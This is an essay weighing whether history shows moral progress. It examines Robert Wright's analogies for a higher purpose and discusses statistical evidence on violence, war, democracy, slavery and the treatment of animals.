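| Independent methods that agree | Ways of detecting the source that would not share the same errors | Conscience and history, though upbringing affects how people read both |
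| Novel predictions | A surprising fact that follows from the source and not from natural causes alone | More tolerance as societies grow more interdependent, which his natural mechanism already predicts |
| Use as a tool | An effect that people produce by means of the source itself | Appeals to a moral order, which can move people whether or not it exists |

Martin Luther King Jr. relied on a moral order at least as much as any physicist relies on electrons, and he helped change American law, so the last row may seem unfair to religious reformers. But his speeches could have had that effect even if no moral order existed, as long as his listeners believed in one. A beam of electrons will change the charge on a niobium ball whether or not anyone believes in electrons.

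A defender could answer that this standard is too strict because morality isn't physics. People accept truths about prime numbers without any physical measurements of them. This is a reasonable defense of moral truth, but it gives up the comparison with electrons, since mathematicians don't accept primes as the hidden cause of a pattern in history.

Another problem with using the electron comparison to argue for a moral order beyond nature is that electrons are part of nature. When physicists infer an unseen cause from a pattern, they infer another natural thing, with effects they can trace. Someone who followed their example closely would look for a natural source of the moral trend.

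Wright's best reply is that he defends only the legitimacy of an imperfect concept. In the afterword, he places both electrons and God "somewhere between illusion and imperfect conception". He suggests that human minds can't grasp what either word refers to, but that a rough picture can still be useful. People who think of the source of morality as a person may interact with the moral order "as productively as possible", given the limits of human nature.

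This answers a critic who says that God must be an illusion because people imagine him with human feelings. But Wright assumes in his reply that the moral order has a source, which is what the comparison was supposed to support. Useful concepts sometimes refer to things that don't exist. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the limits on steam engine efficiency while thinking of heat as a fluid called caloric. His central result survived even though caloric does not exist.

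Jollimore points out that the modest version would also disappoint believers for another reason. If "God" is just a name for whatever explains the moral order, and human nature and natural selection explain it, then God is natural selection. He expects believers to feel they have been victims of a bait-and-switch. Wright remarks that physicists got to choose the word "electron", and Jollimore answers that they had good reasons not to call the particles "fairies" or "leprechauns". The word "God" suggests a being who knows and cares about people, but the pattern alone gives no reason to expect one.

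### Is life on Earth growing up?

In his second analogy, Wright revives an argument by the English clergyman William Paley. In *Natural Theology* (1802), Paley imagined finding a watch on a heath. He said that a stone might have lain there forever, but the parts of a watch fit together to tell the time, and would fail to do so if they had different shapes or positions. He inferred that the watch had a maker. He then argued that eyes and other organs must have a maker too, because their parts also fit together to perform a task.

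Paley considered a watch that could produce other watches. He thought this would only increase our admiration for whoever made the first one. He did not consider a watch whose copies varied, with the better timekeepers leaving more copies.

Charles Darwin's alternative to Paley's designer depends on that variation. Animals differ slightly, offspring inherit many of the differences, and some differences help animals survive and reproduce. Helpful differences therefore become more common, and later ones build on them. An eye can begin as a patch of skin that tells light from dark. A slight hollow lets the animal detect where the light comes from, and a deeper hollow with a narrow opening forms a rough image. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger calculated in 1994 that a flat light-sensitive patch could become an eye like a fish's in under 400,000 generations, even on pessimistic assumptions.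 Each change lasts because it is useful at the time, so the process needs no foresight.

Wright accepts all of this. In his essay on evolution and higher purpose, he builds on Richard Dawkins's remark that Paley was right that living complexity "demands a very special kind of explanation" and wrong only about what the explanation was. Wright takes this to mean that anyone may examine a system for signs of design, if "design" covers the work of natural selection as well as a conscious mind's. He then examines life on Earth as a whole, including human technology.

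One sign Wright looks for is parts that work together, as a squirrel's organs do. Another is how the system develops. A fertilised egg grows into a squirrel as its cells multiply, specialise and join up into a working body. Wright asks readers to imagine a sped-up film of the last few billion years. Single cells would give way to animals. Plants and animals would come to depend on each other's gases, and a clever species would eventually link itself together with information technology. He thinks the result resembles a "giant global brain" that could one day look after the planet somewhat as a squirrel's brain looks after the squirrel.

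Wright has a good answer to the common objection that evolution already explains all this. He points out that biologists can also explain how an egg becomes a squirrel, but they still need to explain why there are eggs that can do this, and the explanation is natural selection among the squirrel's ancestors. He suspects that the first self-copying material on Earth may need a similar explanation, and that it was perhaps literally a seed.

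The difficulty is that an egg and the first living material seem to have produced their results in different ways. A squirrel's egg contains genes that worked in past generations, and those genes guide its growth. This is why identical twins turn out so much alike. As far as anyone knows, the first self-copying molecules contained no instructions for making eyes or brains. Those instructions evolved later, as natural selection kept what worked in each new environment.

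The parts of the living world are also less cooperative than the film suggests. Plants release oxygen as waste, and would do so even if no animal benefited. When microbes first filled the air with oxygen, more than two billion years ago, they probably poisoned many of the organisms then alive. Coyne objects in The New Republic that more than 99 percent of all species have died out. This is weaker evidence against Wright than it sounds, because growing embryos also discard cells, including those between a human embryo's fingers. But nearly all the cells in an embryo share the same genes, so a cell that dies on schedule helps copies of its own genes survive. Extinction usually doesn't help a species' genes survive in this way.

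### One planet and no rivals

Natural selection gave squirrels organs with functions because there were many squirrels, some left more descendants than others, and the descendants resembled their parents. For the same process to give the biosphere a function, there would have to be many biospheres that reproduced, passed on their characteristics and differed in how many offspring they left, but no biosphere is known to have reproduced. Dawkins used this objection in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) against James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, in which living things help to keep the whole planet habitable. Wright concedes that, although biologists can study many organisms, "we have only one data point" on the question of a higher purpose.

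It is hard to tell from a single case how likely the direction was. Wright thinks evolution would probably have produced great intelligence somewhere, given enough time. Coyne (2016), in *Robert Wright in the NYT*, replies that humanlike intelligence arose only once on Earth, as did feathers and elephants' trunks, and nobody calls trunks the purpose of evolution. But the first species to reach human intelligence would always find that it had arisen only once so far, so the lack of other cases shows little about how likely it was.

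The same difficulty counts against Wright. Suppose that life began on a million planets and produced intelligence on only one. The inhabitants of that planet could make Wright's film, and it would show a steady climb from cells to cities. No one on the other planets could make or watch a film with a different ending, so people who watch Wright's film can't conclude from it that evolution was bound to go that way.

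Hume raised a further problem in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), more than twenty years before Paley's book. One of his characters argues that the world looks more like an animal or a plant than a watch, so its origin is more likely to resemble birth, or growth from a seed, than the work of a craftsman. By the same reasoning, if Wright's comparison of the biosphere with a squirrel is convincing, it suggests that the biosphere arose by something like reproduction rather than design.

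Wright can accept this, because Lee Smolin's idea of selection among universes allows for a purpose without a designer. Smolin suggests that universes may reproduce through black holes, with small changes in their physical laws. Universes that made more black holes would leave more offspring, so they would come to outnumber the rest. In versions by Edward Harrison and Louis Crane, intelligent beings learn to make black holes or new universes, so universes that produce intelligence would also leave more offspring.

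This would supply the missing population of competing universes. It would also give intelligence a function in Wright's broad sense, because intelligence would help universes to reproduce. But nobody has observed another universe, let alone one that inherited its laws from a parent. Wright agrees that such a purpose would not be divine. It would not be moral either, because a cruel empire that made many black holes would serve it better than a peaceful one that made none.

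Some of the dispute comes from the word "purpose". *Purpose-Driven Life*, an essay in The American Scholar, argues that evolution creates purpose "from the ground up", since rocks have no problems to solve but amoebas and apes do. On this view, the living world is full of purposes, but it doesn't follow that the whole has one, just as a chess tournament has no aim of its own even though every player is trying to win.

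Even if history developed exactly like a growing animal, that would not show that it is heading somewhere good. Tapeworms also grow to maturity, as do wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive. A world government could link billions of people into a single working system and still treat most of them as slaves. Wright thinks that moral progress has helped societies to join together, and that a peaceful global community would need more of it. These claims about human history need historical evidence, because growth and integration in animals have no moral direction.

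### Aliens, simulations and purpose

Wright's essay *Can Evolution Have a 'Higher Purpose'?*, published in The New York Times in December 2016, defines a higher purpose as a point to life on Earth that comes from something "in some sense beyond it". Wright aims to show that people can believe in such a purpose without believing in anything supernatural.

Wright starts from an interview with William Hamilton, the British biologist who explained how natural selection can favour animals that help their relatives. Hamilton suggested that Earth might be a kind of zoo. Aliens could have planted simple self-copying material here billions of years ago, expecting it to produce something interesting, and might occasionally make adjustments. These would look like miracles but would obey the laws of physics. Wright adds that a purpose can work through a purely mechanical process, as it does in a clock.

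Coyne replies that a clock had a designer and there is no evidence that evolution did. He also accuses Wright of thinking that any process has a purpose if it is "heading somewhere", and says that water molecules head toward a snowflake in that sense. Coyne misreads Wright here, because in the passage Coyne quotes, Wright says only that a process with a purpose would have a direction.

Wright's other example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that people might be living in a computer simulation. Suppose that a fraction *f* of civilisations like ours eventually run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, and that each of these civilisations simulates *N* populations of the original size on average. If simulated people are conscious, the share of all such people who live in simulations is:

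*fN* ÷ (*fN* + 1)

If only one civilisation in a hundred ran simulations, but each of those ran a thousand, *fN* would be 10 and about 91 percent of people would be simulated. Bostrom concluded only that either almost no civilisations reach the necessary technology, or almost none that reach it choose to run such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one.

Wright calls the simulation hypothesis "a God hypothesis", because an intelligence of enormous power would have created our universe for its own reasons. He notes that people who dismiss God out of hand will politely discuss Bostrom's odds that we live in a simulation. Coyne, however, rejects the idea. He says that it is untestable, that it adds needless beings, and that showing that something is possible does not make it probable. Jollimore's rule about names also applies here, since a programmer is very different from what most worshippers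 mean by God.

Coyne is right that a possibility isn't evidence, but Wright says in the essay that he doesn't accept any of these scenarios in particular. The scenarios do show that a purpose behind evolution is a coherent idea, and that a person can consider it without giving up science. But they can't connect that purpose with moral progress, since Bostrom's formula would give the same result if human history had been one long decline.

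A purpose of this kind also wouldn't be transcendent in the sense that the argument from moral progress needs, because its source wouldn't be beyond nature. Hamilton's aliens live within nature, and a programmer outside our universe would presumably live in another one with its own physical laws.

Such a purpose might not be moral either. In the zoo story, life exists to entertain its keepers, who might enjoy wars more than peace treaties. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the philosopher Robert Nozick considered the possibility that the cosmic role of human beings is to be food for passing space travellers. That purpose would come from beyond the Earth, but it would give nobody a reason to let themselves be eaten. Hamilton himself seems to have distinguished this kind of purpose from goodness. In a remark quoted with *Can Evolution Have a ‘Higher Purpose’?* (2016), he said he was open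 to an "ultimate good" of a religious nature, but thought people would have to look for it beyond evolutionary theory, in "promptings" from "some other source".

### Philo's Logos

Wright's third analogy comes closest to a purpose that is both moral and beyond nature. It draws on Philo of Alexandria, a Jewish philosopher born around 20 BCE who tried to reconcile the Hebrew Bible with Greek thought. Philo used the Greek word *logos*, which can mean "word" or "reason", for the principle through which God orders the world. In Wright's account, God conceived the Logos before creating anything, as an architect conceives a blueprint. The Logos then gave history a moral direction, toward a world united "as a single state" under a democratic constitution, and people could cooperate with it by living according to Jewish law. With this idea, Philo could say that God is wholly beyond the material universe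 and still present in it.

Wright sees a modern counterpart to the Logos in the logic of non-zero-sum relationships. People did not invent the fact that cooperation can leave both sides better off, and it will still be true when they are gone. Natural selection gave our ancestors moral feelings because those feelings helped them to cooperate, and Wright describes this as the Logos "at work". In his view, a person who feels the presence of God in prayer is imagining it, but the experience has "a kind of ironic validity" because the moral feelings involved are real products of a logic that "predates and transcends individual people".

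This argument has some merit. The rule that determines whether peace between the two trading cities can last was true before any cities existed, and it would hold for any creatures with the same payoffs, anywhere. If "transcendent" meant only that a truth doesn't depend on any particular person or time, this rule would qualify.

But the same rule also describes when raiding is profitable, and it applies to slave traders as well as to honest merchants. Unlike Philo's Logos, which favoured the good, the logic of games favours whatever the payoffs reward. To equate the two, Wright would have to show that something arranged the payoffs so that cooperation would spread and people would become better, and calling the arrangement "the Logos" does not show this.

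A Slate essay recommending Wright's work includes these questions about such a pattern: "Is it just the way things are? Is it creation? Is it God?" Wright's use of the Logos doesn't help us choose between these answers, because anyone who accepts his account of trade and tolerance will expect the same history whether or not they adopt Philo's word for it.

Philo had other reasons, from scripture and Greek philosophy, for believing that God stood behind the Logos. In 38 CE, mobs in Alexandria drove Jews from their homes and killed many of them, and Philo led a delegation to Rome to plead for his people before the emperor Caligula. Like Theodore Parker, he was sure of God before he looked at events, so the violence gave him no reason to doubt where history was heading.

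## Has history moved in a moral direction, and by whose standard?

Anyone who argues from history to a purpose, unlike Philo, has to find the direction in the historical record. The psychologist Steven Pinker collected much of the evidence in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), where he argues that violence of almost every kind has declined. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), Huemer adds evidence about law and government to Pinker's and concludes that societies across the world have been moving toward liberal values, meaning the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence.

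### The figures in favour

Murder rates are one of the longest data series. Huemer gives the European rate as about 35 killings per 100,000 people a year in 1300 and about 3 today. Historians calculate the medieval rate from coroners' and court records and estimated populations, so it could be well off. Modern medicine also makes the present look less violent than it is, because surgeons save stabbing victims who would once have died. But rates in western Europe had already fallen below 10 per 100,000 by 1800, when surgeons could do little for a stab wound, so medicine can't explain most of the fall.

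Changes in the law are easier to date. Medieval courts could sentence people to death for stealing cabbages or picking up sticks on the Sabbath, and they tortured suspected witches until the suspects confessed and named others. Prussia gave up judicial torture in 1754 and France in the 1780s, and most of the world has since followed. Every country has abolished legal slavery. New Zealand let women vote in national elections in 1893, and most other countries did so after about 1920, though Switzerland did not until 1971. No government in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards. Huemer counts about half of the world's countries as democracies by 2011, using a cut-off of 6 on a scale from −10 to 10.

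Huemer thinks people's values changed along with their institutions. Alexander of Macedon and Peter of Russia were both called "the Great" for conquering their neighbours. In 1804 Aaron Burr, the sitting vice president of the United States, killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel over some disparaging remarks. Huemer says it is hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal.

### How violent was prehistory?

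Huemer says that in societies without a state, other people cause between 10 and 30 percent of all deaths. Pinker puts the figure at about 3 percent for the whole world in the twentieth century, including its wars and genocides. If both are right, a person was several times less likely to be killed by someone else in the twentieth century than in a stateless society.

The evidence for the higher figure comes from seven recent societies studied by anthropologists and sixteen archaeological sites. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected in 2013 that Pinker's very similar list of sites was a selection of unusually violent places. Archaeologists are more likely to publish a paper about violence when they excavate a massacre than when they excavate a cemetery with few signs of violence. In 2016, Hisashi Nakao and colleagues gathered remains from all over Japan, covering some ten thousand years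 in which people lived mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering, and found signs of violent death in about 2 percent of adults. Counts based on skeletons can also be too low, since an arrow through the stomach may leave no mark on bone.

Scholars also disagree about whether the killings were war. In 2013, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 lethal incidents in 21 nomadic foraging societies and found that a single killer acted alone in more than half of them, often over a personal quarrel. This is a good reason to doubt that foragers were constantly at war. It matters less to the question of moral progress, because people killed in personal quarrels still died violently.

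Conditions also varied over the long span of prehistory. McCool, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions*, modelled 10,000 years of history in the central Andes and found that peace lasted when the climate was stable and fewer people were competing for resources. If violence rose and fell with climate and population, there was no single prehistoric level for the modern world to improve on. A historian could show a steep decline or a gentle rise depending on the starting century. Some early societies were certainly far more dangerous than modern Europe, but the samples are too few and too uneven to show that most were.

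### Has war declined?

Pinker's claim about war mainly concerns the period since 1945, which historians call the long peace because the great powers have mostly avoided fighting one another directly. The claim is hard to test because a handful of wars account for most of the deaths. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates this by supposing that the heights of Americans followed the same pattern as the sizes of wars, with the average unchanged. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past a long line of these people might see nobody over a metre for hours, even though the line still included giants. Similarly, a long period without a very large war does not by itself show that such wars have become less likely.

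Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They used extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, extreme events, and adjusted it because no war can kill more people than are alive. They estimated that the true average death toll of large conflicts is about twice that in the historical record, because the record probably doesn't yet include the worst conflicts that the same process could produce.

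They also measured the gaps between wars. Conflicts that killed more than five million people began 93 years apart on average. If such wars arrive at random at that rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is:

e^(−60/93) = 0.52

Sixty quiet years therefore had about a 50% chance of occurring. This result doesn't contradict the long peace, although Cirillo and Taleb present their results as doing so. As they write later, the data neither support nor oppose a lasting change.

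They also object to Pinker's habit of expressing past death tolls as a share of world population. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million people, compared with 73 million in the Second World War. But the world held only about 240 million people in the eighth century, so the rebellion killed 5.4 percent of humanity and the Second World War 3.2 percent. The figure of 13 million is very doubtful. It comes from a fall in the tax census count, which may be partly because the rebellion left fewer officials to do the counting.

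Pinker's measure does give the likelihood that a person died violently, which is a reasonable thing to want to know. If the population doubles and the number of killings stays the same, each person is safer, even if nobody has become less warlike. Clauset points out that dividing by world population assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen bloodier. A fall in risk that comes only from population growth is very weak evidence of moral change.

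Clauset's test uses 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He calls a war large if it is in the deadliest quarter, with more than about 26,600 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars became about half as frequent after 1940. To test whether this could be chance, Clauset kept the dates on which wars had started, gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical list, and repeated this many times. Of these simulated histories, 62 percent contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. He calculated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it clearly differed from chance. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes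 his remark that the peace has so far "simply balanced the books" after the violence of the two world wars.

The 62 percent is the chance of finding such a peace somewhere in the two centuries. A defender of Pinker could fairly say that 1945 was chosen because nuclear weapons and the United Nations both date from that year, not by searching for a quiet period. The chance for one period chosen in advance is smaller. Twenty-four large wars in 181 years is an average of 8.5 per 64 years, and if wars arrive at random, the chance of five or fewer in 64 years is about 15 percent. That is more suggestive but still not strong evidence, because five wars would be at most 2.3 times as probable if the rate had fallen as if it had stayed the same.

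Clauset's test would need another century of data to detect a halving of large wars, so it would miss many real improvements. His result therefore doesn't show that nothing changed. He acknowledges this and concludes only that any change can't have been dramatic.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller went further in *Only the Dead* (2019). Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes his finding that, leaving aside the world wars, the rate at which states start conflicts roughly quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. Even after that fall, the rate could have been well above its 1815 level. According to Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he also found no long-term decline in how deadly wars are. He estimated that if states keep fighting fifty wars a century, there is about a 13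 percent chance that a war in the next century will kill more than 1 percent of humanity in battle.

In his review of Braumoeller's book, the economist Michael Spagat accepts the finding that states have not steadily become slower to start conflicts, but rejects the claim that wars are as deadly as before. Braumoeller compared wars before and after the Second World War, could not show a difference in one feature of their sizes, and concluded that they were the same. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Spagat adds that Pinker claimed only a jagged and reversible decline, mostly since 1945, not a smooth one over centuries.

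Some later tests support Pinker. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of every size, where earlier work had concentrated on the largest, and found that the pattern of battle deaths most likely changed in 1950. But an earlier version of the analysis, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, used only the 51 biggest wars and gave 1965. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists other dates from other studies, including the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. There may have been a change for the better in the middle of the twentieth century, but the trend is not yet secure, because its estimated starting date depends so much on the method.

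Even counting wars involves a choice. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, asks whether to count all wars or wars per country, since there are now many more countries that could fight. If the number of countries grew from 50 to 190, the number of possible pairs of enemies would rise from 1,225 to 17,955, and the rate of war per pair would fall by more than 90 percent even if the number of wars stayed the same. Reiter and his colleagues also found wars since 1945 that are missing from the standard list, including one between France and Tunisia in 1961.

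Reiter ended hopefully, writing that there had been no war between states since 2003, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine, and that the world had not gone seventeen years without one since before Napoleon. Less than two years later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the 1850s, the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle also argued that wars were growing rarer. In a passage quoted in *Forecasting* (2020), he cites as evidence nearly forty years of peace, which the Crimean War had just ended.

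### The record up to 2025

The newest figures on armed conflict weaken the optimists' case. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden recorded 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since its series began in 1946. It counts a conflict when the fighting kills at least 25 people in a year. According to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026), eight of the 65 were between states, twice as many as the year before. Therese Pettersson, who manages the project, told Arizona Public Radio (2026) that the war between Russia and Ukraine caused about 62 percent of the deaths in conflicts involving states. But Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, reports that fighting between groups such as drug cartels killed about 14,500 people, the fewest since 2013.

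*Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) puts total deaths from organised violence in 2025 at about 245,000 in its executive summary and more than 255,000 in its abstract. Either figure makes 2025 one of the worst years since the Cold War. The rate was about 3 deaths per 100,000 people, roughly the same as Huemer's figure for murder in modern Europe. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the Second World War killed more than 500 per 100,000 in an average year. How violent 2025 seems therefore depends on the period it is compared with.

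Democracy has suffered a clearer reversal. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg asks thousands of experts to rate each country's elections, courts and freedoms, and combines the answers into a score from 0 to 1. The institute's latest report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies. The average score across countries has fallen back to its 1995 level. When countries are weighted by population, the average is back to its 1978 level, because several of the countries that declined have very large populations. The share of the world's people living in democracies has fallen from half in 2005 to 26 percent now.

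India accounts for most of that last drop because it has about 18 percent of the world's population and the institute now classes it as an autocracy. A critic who thinks the experts have judged India too harshly could dispute the headline figure, but the decline extends well beyond India. Nord and colleagues find that 44 countries are becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic.

Huemer's 2016 claim that democracy appeared "poised to take over the globe" now looks wrong, at least for his own generation. But there were no democracies in 1800 and there are 87 today, so two decades of decline have erased only part of a two-century rise. Those who believe history moves in a moral direction can call this a setback, but they should also say how long a setback would have to last to count against their view, and hardly any of them do.

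### Better codes and better conduct

In The New Republic, Coyne borrows a distinction from the philosopher A. C. Grayling that helps with several of these series. "Ethics" is the principles that people write into law, religion and philosophy, and "morality" is how they actually behave. India outlaws discrimination by caste, he says, but in much of the country the law has had little effect on how people treat one another. He thinks codes have improved somewhat over history, while conduct "may have barely budged".

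Many countries have stopped recognising people as property without also making it a crime to hold a slave. Mauritania, the last country to abolish slavery, did not make it a crime until 2007. In 2020 the legal scholars Katarina Schwarz and Jean Allain found that almost half of the world's countries still had no criminal law against slavery as such. In those countries, a person who treats someone as property may have committed no specific offence.

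The International Labour Organization, the campaign group Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration estimated that 49.6 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021, up from their estimate of 40.3 million for 2016. About 28 million were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages. The total is around one person in 160 worldwide. In the United States in 1860, about one person in eight was enslaved, and the law helped owners recover people who ran away. The modern definition is also broader, since few officials in 1860 would have called a forced marriage slavery. Abolition therefore changed conduct a great deal, but tens of millions of people have yet to benefit from it.

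Torture is another case where law has changed more than practice. More than 170 countries have joined the United Nations convention against it. Yet Coyne writes that "when we torture, we do so secretly", and Nord and colleagues report that torture is growing substantially worse in 33 countries. The secrecy is at least a sign that governments expect disapproval, which medieval judges did not.

Coyne's pessimism about conduct is harder to reconcile with the murder figures, since a fall from 35 to 3 is a change in what people do. He answers that people may be more law-abiding only because modern states are better at catching criminals. This is plausible, and Pinker gives strong government much of the credit, but it concerns people's motives rather than their conduct. If only the police stop a man from stabbing his neighbour, he has not become a better person, although his neighbour is safer.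 Codes, conduct and character can each improve without the others, and historians have good long-run evidence only for codes and conduct.

Sometimes people do adopt a new code and change their conduct at about the same time. Sweden banned all physical punishment of children in 1979. Surveys suggest that most Swedish parents hit their small children in the 1960s, and that only about one in ten did so by 2000. Attitudes had begun to change before the ban, so the law doesn't explain the whole decline, and probably few of these parents were afraid of the police.

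The treatment of animals is the most serious evidence against a general improvement in conduct. Coyne lists their better treatment among the real advances of recent centuries, and mentions the strict rules that biologists must follow in experiments. Many countries have passed laws against cruelty to animals. But people now kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens, compared with fewer than 10 billion in the early 1960s. Fish farms kill roughly 80 to 170 billion fish a year. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, estimates that about three-quarters of farmed land animals live in industrial farms, many of them in cages or crowded sheds.

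Whether industrial farming outweighs the improvements for human beings depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters. Huemer defines liberal values as the equality of persons, so industrial farming barely affects the trend he describes. Someone who gave a chicken's suffering even a hundredth of the weight of a person's might conclude that the last sixty years have been the worst in history. Coyne notes that conservative critics are also pessimistic, but because of divorce, abortion and drug use. All of them can agree about the figures and still disagree about whether there has been moral progress.

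### How a directionless history can look like progress

A simple model shows how judging the past by present values can, by itself, make history appear to move in a moral direction. In the model, a society has many yes-or-no moral attitudes, such as whether it is acceptable to own slaves or to charge interest. Each century, every attitude has the same probability *p* of flipping, whichever side it is on, so neither side is favored.

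Let *A*(*t*) be the share of attitudes on which people *t* centuries ago agreed with people today. It starts at 1, since people today agree with themselves. An attitude that matches today's at one date will also match it a century earlier if it did not flip in between, and an attitude that doesn't match will do so if it did flip. So:

*A*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *p*) × *A*(*t*) + *p* × (1 − *A*(*t*))

The solution is:

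*A*(*t*) = ½ × (1 + (1 − 2*p*)^*t*)

If one attitude in ten flips each century, *p* is 0.1 and the expected agreement is:

| Centuries ago | Agreement with today |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 20 | 51% |

A historian in this society would see a thousand years of moral progress, with people going from being right only about half the time to being right about everything. The progress would also seem to speed up, since agreement rises by 1.3 percentage points in the first of those ten centuries and by 10 points in the last. Huemer says the real trend has accelerated in the last two hundred years, and he may be right, but a random history would give the same impression.

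The model works equally well in the other direction. Someone who lived a thousand years ago and could see the future would see her descendants' agreement with her fall to 90 percent after one century and 55 percent after ten. Taking her own views as the truth, she would call this a long moral decline. Both observers would be measuring only how much the other's views differed from their own.

Huemer's observation that attitudes hardly ever move the other way is also less impressive than it sounds. If there are only two possible views on a question and people today differ from their ancestors, the change must have been toward today's view. A person who approves of today's views will therefore approve of every lasting change. The choice of examples also matters. People think of slavery, torture and duelling because attitudes toward them have changed. Hardly anyone lists the disapproval of theft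 or the duty to care for one's children, on which medieval and modern villagers would agree.

Huemer argues that the trend is not a random walk, because the changes have gone the same way for centuries, have affected nearly every society, and all fit one outlook, liberalism. He contrasts liberalism with an invented doctrine, "schliberalism", which holds that fetuses have rights, pleasure is good and people may break their promises. Random changes would be more likely to produce a jumble like that than a set of views that all express equal respect for persons.

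The coherence of the changes is hard to explain under the random model, which treats every attitude as independent. It would be stronger evidence if people had identified the common theme before seeing the result, since a clever enough philosopher can find one in almost any set of opinions. Some people did identify it in advance. The Marquis de Condorcet, writing in hiding from the French revolutionary government in 1793 and 1794, predicted the end of slavery and colonial rule, equality between the sexes, and a time when people would regard war as a terrible crime. Most of this was far from normal opinion in his day, and much of it has come true. He is only one forecaster, and historians remember him partly because he was right, but his predictions would have been much less likely to come true if history had no direction.

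### What a real arrow would look like

In a history with a real direction, societies would adopt a view more often than they abandoned it. Suppose that a society without the view adopts it with probability *a* per century, and a society with it gives it up with probability *b*. In the long run, the share of societies that hold it will settle at:

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, the share is one half, as in the random model. If *a* is 0.19 and *b* is 0.01, it is 95 percent. A researcher could estimate *a* and *b* by choosing a view beforehand and counting the moves in each direction, and nobody's present opinions would affect the count. Nord and colleagues provide something close to such a count for democracy. In 2005, 27 countries were becoming more democratic and 12 less so. In 2025, 18 were becoming more democratic and 44 less so. Moves toward democracy must have been more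 common than moves away from it over two centuries, since there are now 87 democracies, but recently they have been less common.

A lack of reversals in one society is weaker evidence than it seems. In the random model with *p* at 0.1, about 87 percent of the attitudes that differ from those of a thousand years ago will have changed exactly once. These changes will look permanent, although nothing in the model prevents them from reversing. The evidence is much stronger when many societies share the same record. Huemer's chart of abolition covers 49 countries. If each had a one-in-ten chance of bringing slavery back within a century, the chance that none would is 0.9^49, or about 0.6 percent.

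Moral gains have sometimes been reversed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. Islamic State openly revived the enslavement of captives in Iraq in 2014. But no recognised government has restored legal slavery for long since the nineteenth century, and women's right to vote has been almost as durable since the 1920s. These two changes are the best evidence that history has moved in a moral direction. Democracy is much weaker evidence because it has collapsed dozens of times, and the evidence on war is too limited to support a conclusion.

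The calculation for 49 countries assumes that each decided independently, but they did not. Brazil ended its slave trade in 1850 after British warships entered its harbours, and empires that had once shipped slaves imposed abolition on many colonies. Francis Galton raised this problem in 1889, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented statistics on the customs of several hundred societies and Galton asked how many of them had copied one another. If the 49 abolitions amount to only five independent decisions, the chance of no reversals rises from 0.6 percent to 59 percent.

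Convergence is therefore most persuasive when societies reach the same view from different starting points and without much contact. Korea is a partial example. Slaves had once made up perhaps a third of its population, and in 1801, when the country had almost no dealings with the West, the government freed some 66,000 slaves it owned. Its motives were partly financial, and private slavery continued until the end of the century. Cases this independent are rare because the liberal trend has been strongest in the two centuries when steamships, empires and telegraphs brought nearly every society into contact. Whether moral truth or something else explains the convergence is a further question.

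Moral convergence, even without reversals, would not show that the change was for the better. English has spread to almost every country over the same period, with few retreats, but that does not make it the correct language. The judgement of people who have lived under both the old and new arrangements might help distinguish improvement from mere spread, since they at least know what they are comparing.

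Black Americans, both enslaved and free, overwhelmingly rejected slavery. Several hundred thousand people escaped to the Union army during the American Civil War. In the 1850s, a number of Southern states passed laws that allowed free Black people to choose a master and become slaves. Very few did, and many of those only wanted to avoid being expelled from the state and separated from their families. Plenty of slaveholders, who had also lived both under slavery and after its abolition, preferred slavery. But Abraham Lincoln observed that the people who wrote books defending slavery as a good thing never wished to become slaves themselves.

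Judgements about democracy are more divided. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of formerly communist countries, 85 percent of Poles approved of the change to a multiparty system, but only 43 percent of Russians did. Some respondents were too young to remember communism, and the Russians who did remember it may have been judging the poverty and disorder of the 1990s as much as the elections. A change that people welcome in one country and regret in another may be good only under certain conditions.

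Researchers cannot survey farm animals on this question, but they can test what the animals want. Hens about to lay will push through a heavy door to reach a nest box, which the standard battery cage does not provide.

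## Is moral truth the best explanation of the spread of liberal values?

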